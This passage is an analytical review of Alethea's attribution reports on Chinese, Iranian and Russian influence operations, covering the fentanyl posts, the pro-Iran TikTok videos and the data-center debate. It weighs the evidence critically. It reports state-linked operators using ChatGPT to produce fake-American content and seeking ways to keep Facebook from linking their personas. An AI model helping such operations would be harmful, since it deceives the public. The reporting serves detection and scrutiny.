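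Alethea attributed the campaign to Spamouflage with high confidence, on the strength of several clues that vary a good deal in quality.

The phrase "Capital is bloodthirsty" appears in at least 15 of 388 posts. Alethea treats it as a literal translation of a Chinese expression. That is probably right, though Marx himself compared capital to a vampire, and an English-speaking Marxist might write something similar. The video subtitles are stronger evidence. One says "falling into depravity" where the English called for an ordinary word for falling, apparently because the Chinese word can also describe moral decline. Such mistakes suggest that the text was first written in Chinese, but they don't identify who wrote it, since Chinese speakers live in many countries and hold many opinions.

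One YouTube channel had a video titled "4月23日", which Alethea reads as Chinese for April 23. The date is written the same way in Japanese, so the title alone doesn't prove the language is Chinese, though the subtitles make that the more likely reading. The style of the subtitles also matched the default captions in CapCut, a Chinese-owned video editor, but CapCut is popular worldwide, so the match is very weak evidence of a Chinese link.

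Several illustrations also appeared on Westca.com, a Chinese-language portal based in Vancouver. An image search can show that a picture was on a website, but not who made it or who copied it from there. The operators may only have been readers of the site. On their own, the shared images would fit someone in Canada as well as someone in China.

The posting times are more informative. All 348 posts that Alethea timed fell between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Beijing, 99.4 percent of them on weekdays, with a dip at lunchtime. In New York those hours run from the evening until early morning, so the supposed Americans were posting mostly at night. The weekday pattern and the lunchtime dip suggest paid work. But they don't establish where the operators were or who employed them, because Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia share Beijing's time, and private contractors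 and police units both keep office hours. FDD had better evidence of location for the network it examined, because X's location labels placed several accounts in Hong Kong or showed they had connected through the Chinese version of X's Android app.

Alethea does not explain how it reached its totals of 348 and 388 posts. The difference of 40 matches the number of posts from the mostly suspended accounts, so the timing analysis may have left those out. Even then, the three X accounts made 253 of the 348 posts, and the other 95 came from elsewhere.

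Alethea also considers the match between the campaign's posts and a May 12 statement by China's ambassador "too tight to be coincidental". The ambassador denied that China created the fentanyl crisis and cited a 37.5 percent fall in American fentanyl deaths, a figure the campaign also used. Alethea says the campaign was already making the same case four to six weeks earlier, so the operators can't simply have copied it from the ambassador. But Alethea doesn't say when they first used the figure, and the rest was Beijing's public position, which anyone could repeat.

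Together, the clues make it likely that Chinese speakers worked on the campaign as a job. The identical text and shared images show that they coordinated their accounts. But the link to Spamouflage depends on resemblance. Alethea names no account, domain or server from an earlier Spamouflage network, so moderate confidence would have suited this evidence better.

### The claims about Bluesky and AI systems

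Alethea says the five Bluesky accounts "appear to represent" the first public attribution of covert Spamouflage activity on the platform, but elsewhere in the report it makes the claim without "appear". Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations". The user said the teams behind these operations had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents. OpenAI then found five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on December 5, 2024, and smaller batches imitating two other critics of Beijing. The user's activity also led OpenAI to a website it had already connected to Spamouflage.

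OpenAI did not attribute the Bluesky accounts, writing only that they resembled what the user had described. Alethea may therefore have been the first to state outright that particular Bluesky accounts belonged to Spamouflage, though at least one earlier publication had documented such activity. Bluesky's only known action is a general removal of state-linked accounts. Hong (2026), a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that Bluesky had deleted 8,526 such accounts in a year, but did not say whether Alethea's five were among them.

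Alethea published Pharmaflage in two versions. In the one presented as original research, it argues that the posts form a stock of material that search engines can index and state media can quote. In the other, a case study written around customers' concerns, it goes further and calls the posts "content engineered to be absorbed and repeated" by AI models. Alethea infers this only from the posts being public, numerous and repetitive, which has been true of Spamouflage since 2019. It does not report testing a chatbot, searching training data or finding instructions from the operators.

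The operators may keep producing posts that few people read because their units report their output to superiors. The user whom OpenAI banned was writing status reports, one of which recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

### Reach

Most posts in the Pharmaflage data had no likes or replies and only tens of views. Other researchers have found similarly low engagement. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles that attacked Tibetan exile leaders before an April vote. The network shared one post more than 300 times without any response from real users, although another post started a discussion in a Tibetan group. DFRLab found that the network had also posted about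 fentanyl in the United States, which gives some independent support to Alethea's attribution.

Spamouflage has occasionally reached a wider audience. From the second half of 2020, Chinese diplomats, Latin American news stations and politicians in several countries shared some of its content, according to FDD (2024). In 2024, Graphika's *The #Americans* identified 15 X accounts and one TikTok account posing as US citizens or campaigners. Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* reported that a post mocking President Biden, from a fake conservative outlet in the same operation, reached 1.5 million views. None of the networks in Alethea's three reports came close to that many views.

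View counts are a poor guide to harm when the target is a small group. A false flyer for an event, for example, only has to mislead the few dozen people who had planned to attend. Graphika found that in January 2025, Spamouflage accounts posed as Safeguard Defenders and called for the overthrow of Spain's government after deadly floods in Valencia. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) reports that in June and July 2026, accounts on Facebook and X spread altered flyers for a Safeguard Defenders event and for Tibetan and Uyghur protests.

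## Pro-Iranian videos on TikTok and the dispute over American data centers

In late February 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a cluster of TikTok accounts began posting AI-generated videos of women in flight suits and Revolutionary Guard uniforms, posing in front of fighter jets with Iranian flags. The women say "Habibi, come to Iran," a play on a TikTok trend of inviting viewers to glamorous places. According to Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*, the videos received more than 25 million views within days.

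The accounts were almost certainly working together. Most were created around February 2026 and had posted only these videos and other pro-regime material. Their names were either variations on "Fatimah" with digits added or random strings of letters, and they all used the same caption about Iranians raising their voices for freedom, justice and human rights. People joining a trend also copy one another's captions, but that would not explain the names or the lack of other posts. Alethea doesn't say how many accounts it found.

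Alethea reached no definitive attribution, because the accounts "lack sufficient identifying metadata". It concludes from the videos' timing and message that they "may be part of" a wider Iranian wartime effort. Yet one heading in the same report, "Co-Opting Dissent to Serve the State", is worded as if the state's involvement were established. The heading refers to the hashtags on the videos, among them #WomanLifeFreedom, which Iranian protesters made famous in 2022. Alethea suggests that the operators wanted to take over the protesters' language, drown out their posts or give the Islamic Republic a modern face. The operators may also have used the hashtag because it was popular. Wars attract people who farm views for money as well as propagandists, as with the YouTube channels that DFRLab investigated. Alethea does not discuss whether the TikTok videos were made for profit.

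The 25 million figure is a poor measure of how many people watched. Some of these accounts had millions of likes and no followers. TikTok recommends videos to users who don't follow the account, so an account with few followers can have a large real audience, but millions of real viewers would normally produce at least a few followers. Alethea reasonably reads the mismatch as a sign of artificial amplification. But software that likes a video can also play it, so many of the views may be artificial too. Alethea accepts the view count when it warns of "massive reach", even though it treats the engagement as fake when arguing that the accounts were coordinated. Even real views count plays, so one person who watches five clips adds five views. Only TikTok could say how many different people watched, and in which countries.

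Alethea also contributed to a New York Times investigation of Iran's wartime messaging. In *New Reporting Highlights the Role of Narrative Warfare*, Alethea says it showed how Iranian messages presented a strike on the South Pars gas field as part of a joint American and Israeli campaign, although US leaders had distanced themselves from the strike. It also pointed out a recurring image of a crying soldier, meant to suggest that the enemy's morale was breaking. Because Alethea was analyzing what Iran said, its findings don't depend on tracing hidden operators. Its summary doesn't give the number of posts or the size of their audience.

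### Meta's and Clemson's evidence on Iranian networks

Two other investigations of Iranian networks, both published on March 11, 2026, had better evidence of where the operators were. Meta announced it had removed about 300 accounts and pages from Facebook and Instagram. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* describes invented people with detailed backstories, including a political scientist and a satirical cartoonist, who befriended Americans before bringing up politics. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but few real users engaged with them. Meta based its attribution on coordinated behaviour and links to Iranian operations it had already identified.

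A second removal followed in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that Meta had taken down four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, some of which posed as ordinary Americans and shared anti-Republican memes. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*. The movement, a campaign group, calls the network "Iranian regime-linked", but Meta described the accounts as having links to actors based in Iran, which leaves open whether the government was involved.

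*From Texas to Tehran*, by the Clemson University researchers Murray and Linvill (2026), describes at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky and attributes them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Some posed as women in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, others as people in England, Scotland and Ireland. The Jerusalem Post, which counts 61 accounts, reports that X's data showed five had connected through the Iranian version of its Android app and ten through the West Asian version. Instagram placed eight of the nine accounts on its platform in Iran. Some of the supposed Britons seem to have used VPNs to appear to be in Britain or the United States, but this did not hide the version of the app.

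Their behaviour is even stronger evidence. Within 24 hours of the start of the war, accounts that had posted for months about Scottish independence, Irish reunification or American immigration raids began posting Iranian war propaganda. Real Scottish nationalists would not all have changed the subject on the same day. The timing of the TikTok videos is weaker evidence because those accounts had no earlier behaviour to compare. The switch and the location data are good evidence that the accounts were directed from Iran, but neither shows whether the Guard or another Iranian body was responsible.

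The TikTok network also looks unlike these operations. Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian operators create accounts "by hand" and build influence inside particular communities, whereas the TikTok accounts were new and disposable. This is only weak evidence against attributing the network to Iran, since Iran also circulated Lego-style propaganda videos during the war.

### Data centers: about four mentions a day

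In July 2026, many American communities were fighting the construction of data centers, which house the computers that AI systems run on, over their use of power and water. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), published on July 9 and updated on August 4, presents Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran as amplifying that opposition. Alethea states that the opposition is real and that foreign states did not create it. It sorts the foreign activity into three layers: state media, covert operations and AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated content made in bulk.

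In the first layer, Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media from January to June, or about four a day, which is little more than one a day per country. Masley notes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that The New York Times called this a small fraction of each country's coverage of AI. Alethea gives no baseline, such as mentions in the same outlets a year earlier or in the state broadcasters of friendly countries over the same months. American newspapers covered data centers heavily, so any foreign outlet that covers American news would have mentioned them too.

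The examples include a segment on Russia's RT about communities resisting "high-tech data centers", a China Daily piece on rising American electricity bills, and claims by Iranian outlets that the buildings had Israeli links. About 46 Chinese articles celebrated China's own construction and contrasted it with American failure, and Alethea found similar themes on Chinese-language sites aimed at readers in China. Most of these outlets publish under their own names, so their coverage is open propaganda rather than an influence operation. Portal Kombat, the Russian-linked republishing network, comes closer to an influence operation. It accused "techno-warehouses" of stealing rural Americans' water.

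### The covert layer and the Facebook pages

In the report's best-documented covert operation, Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories on fake news sites, targeted a data center that the company Firebird was building with Nvidia chips at Hrazdan, Armenia. One story, on an imitation of the technology site TechCrunch, predicted a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Another, on a fake Gizmodo page under a real journalist's name, said the power supply could not support the site. Alethea says its Artemis software classed the narrative about the data center as coordinated.

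Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* provides firmer evidence. CopyCop is its name for Storm-1516. The operators registered the fake TechCrunch domain three days before the story appeared, and a stylesheet on the site matched ones on domains the operation had used before. Few people saw the first story. A third, on July 7, was a fake Iranian military threat to bomb the data center. It got more than 1.6 million views, 1.4 million of them on a single post. Alethea's August update doesn't include that story.

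Recorded Future attributes the campaign to Armenia's turn away from Russia, and other research on the operation supports this. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against the country, and ISD's *Russia’s information operations target Armenia amid elections* (2026) reports that the operation targeted Armenia more than any other country between April 2025 and April 2026. The stories about Firebird added a new target to this existing effort. They show that Russian operators will attack a data center when it suits them, but they are weak evidence that those operators are trying to stop one in Virginia or Utah.

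Alethea's other example of covert activity is a post titled "America against data centers" by Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel. Western authorities link Rybar to a sanctioned Russian state conglomerate, and the State Department concluded that it had run a disguised account about the Texas border in 2024, but this post appeared on Rybar's own channel. Rybar also argued that American resistance to data centers was organic. Alethea interprets this argument as an attempt to discredit accusations of foreign interference in advance. That may be right, but Alethea also describes the resistance as organic.

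The third layer includes Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", whose anonymous operators in Bangladesh posted AI-generated pictures attacking data centers. The pages deceive readers about their origin, but Alethea shows no link to any state, and advertising money would explain them. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek had already said that such pages may exist only "for monetization purposes". Graphika had followed the debate for a year and found American users leading it. Alethea compares a set of near-identical TikTok news videos to financial and sports content farms. It also includes a candidate for state office who made a Lego-style video against data centers, supposedly borrowing from Iran. But Americans knew Lego animation long before the war, and an American candidate's video is not foreign influence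 even if it borrowed from Iran.

Alethea is also inconsistent about how far the foreign influence effort has progressed. It says it sees the "early signatures" of a foreign playbook, but a few lines later it says data centers are the first industry where the playbook "has fully played out". It warns of stalled permits and abandoned projects but doesn't connect any of them to a foreign post.

### OpenAI's comic strips

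OpenAI found the clearest example of a covert, state-linked attempt to reach Americans about American data centers. It reported the campaign on June 10, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), after banning two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Alethea's August version describes a comic strip from the campaign, made with ChatGPT and styled as the work of a Maryland news outlet, that blamed data centers for high electricity bills.

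The operators of the first cluster, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for images and short English comments to be posted by people posing as Americans. The cluster's comic strips were about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. Fake accounts on X posted them with links to genuine news stories. The operators probably worked for the private Chinese company with provincial government clients mentioned earlier. They also asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to write, and for help with reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep Facebook from detecting links between them.

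The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", had little to do with data centers. It produced cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy, and its operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a site with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for, but it tied them to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

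OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Category One is for activity on one platform with no sign of reaching beyond it. Most posts had little or no engagement, and OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is more credible because the company depends on data centers and was itself a target, so it had reason to make the threat look large. OpenAI calls the claims about leaked data false but doesn't say the same about the claims on electricity prices.

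### How the story travelled

In early June, before Alethea had published anything on the subject, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI director and two White House advisers that evidence strongly suggested foreign influence campaigns. Masley found that the letter relied mainly on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, and by the organisation Power the Future. Much of the money described in those reports came from European climate donors. Around the same time, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money", according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR report that found little direct evidence for such claims.

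The New York Times reported Alethea's findings on July 9. The article's opening paragraphs, reproduced in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, combine Alethea's analysis with OpenAI's comic strip and the Armenian video, and add that the effect on public opinion "remains to be seen". According to Alethea's summary, its analyst McKenzie Sadeghi told the paper that the topic invites manipulation because data centers matter locally in all 50 states, are always in the news and fit existing grievances. These same qualities would attract a content farm as much as a government.

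According to Alethea, NBC News then mentioned the research in an investigation of little-known data center developers. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving AI, listed the Armenian stories as *Incident 1581* based on two reports, Alethea's and the Times article that drew on it. Owen (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited the Times for the comic strips in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* and asked state officials to separate organic debate from narratives that Beijing starts or fuels.

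Nearly three months after OpenAI's report, X announced that it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. The announcement had 3.2 million views. Axios' headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, was stronger than the facts in the article justified. Linvill searched for the posts in a Clemson archive of suspended accounts, using a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, though the hashtag may have missed other posts. He also recognised some of the material from OpenAI's report, so the apparently new campaign was at least partly the one OpenAI had already described.

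### The critics and Alethea's answer

Some of the sharpest criticism was about reports from organizations other than Alethea. WIRED was writing about the Bitcoin Policy Institute when it objected that Chinese state media were only repeating stories that American outlets had run many times. Linvill called X's announcement a "non-story", and DiResta, also writing about X, warned that foreign involvement could become an excuse to dismiss genuine opposition. Masley doubts that China has had much effect but calls Alethea's report the most serious evidence of foreign interference in the debate.

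Richards (2026) addresses Alethea directly in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*. Richards accepts that the posts and accounts exist and finds no factual errors, but objects to grouping fabricated stories with accurate journalism. The thermal-camera footage that pro-Russian accounts circulated appears to have come from PBS. Chinese articles about electricity bills drew on concerns that Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the Times had already published. Much of this material was intended for readers outside the United States.

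Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to. The second point is partly right, because a comic strip about a real price rise is still deceptive if its author in China poses as an American. But that argument doesn't apply to China Daily, which readers can see is Chinese. The statement about impact is honest, but it leaves the warning about stalled permits unsupported.

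In *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, Roth (2026), of the media-watch group Project Censored, worries about how officials and companies will use the findings. Alethea offers to help clients tell organic opposition from amplified opposition, and Roth fears that critics of AI will keep quiet to avoid having their opposition labeled as amplified. Alethea insists that the opposition is real, which offers critics some protection if readers get to that statement. A Gallup poll in March found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their area.

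In May, before Alethea's report, Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned Utah data center, called local opponents "proxies for the Chinese government". He later admitted he had "no evidence" and, as Richards reports, now faces a defamation suit.
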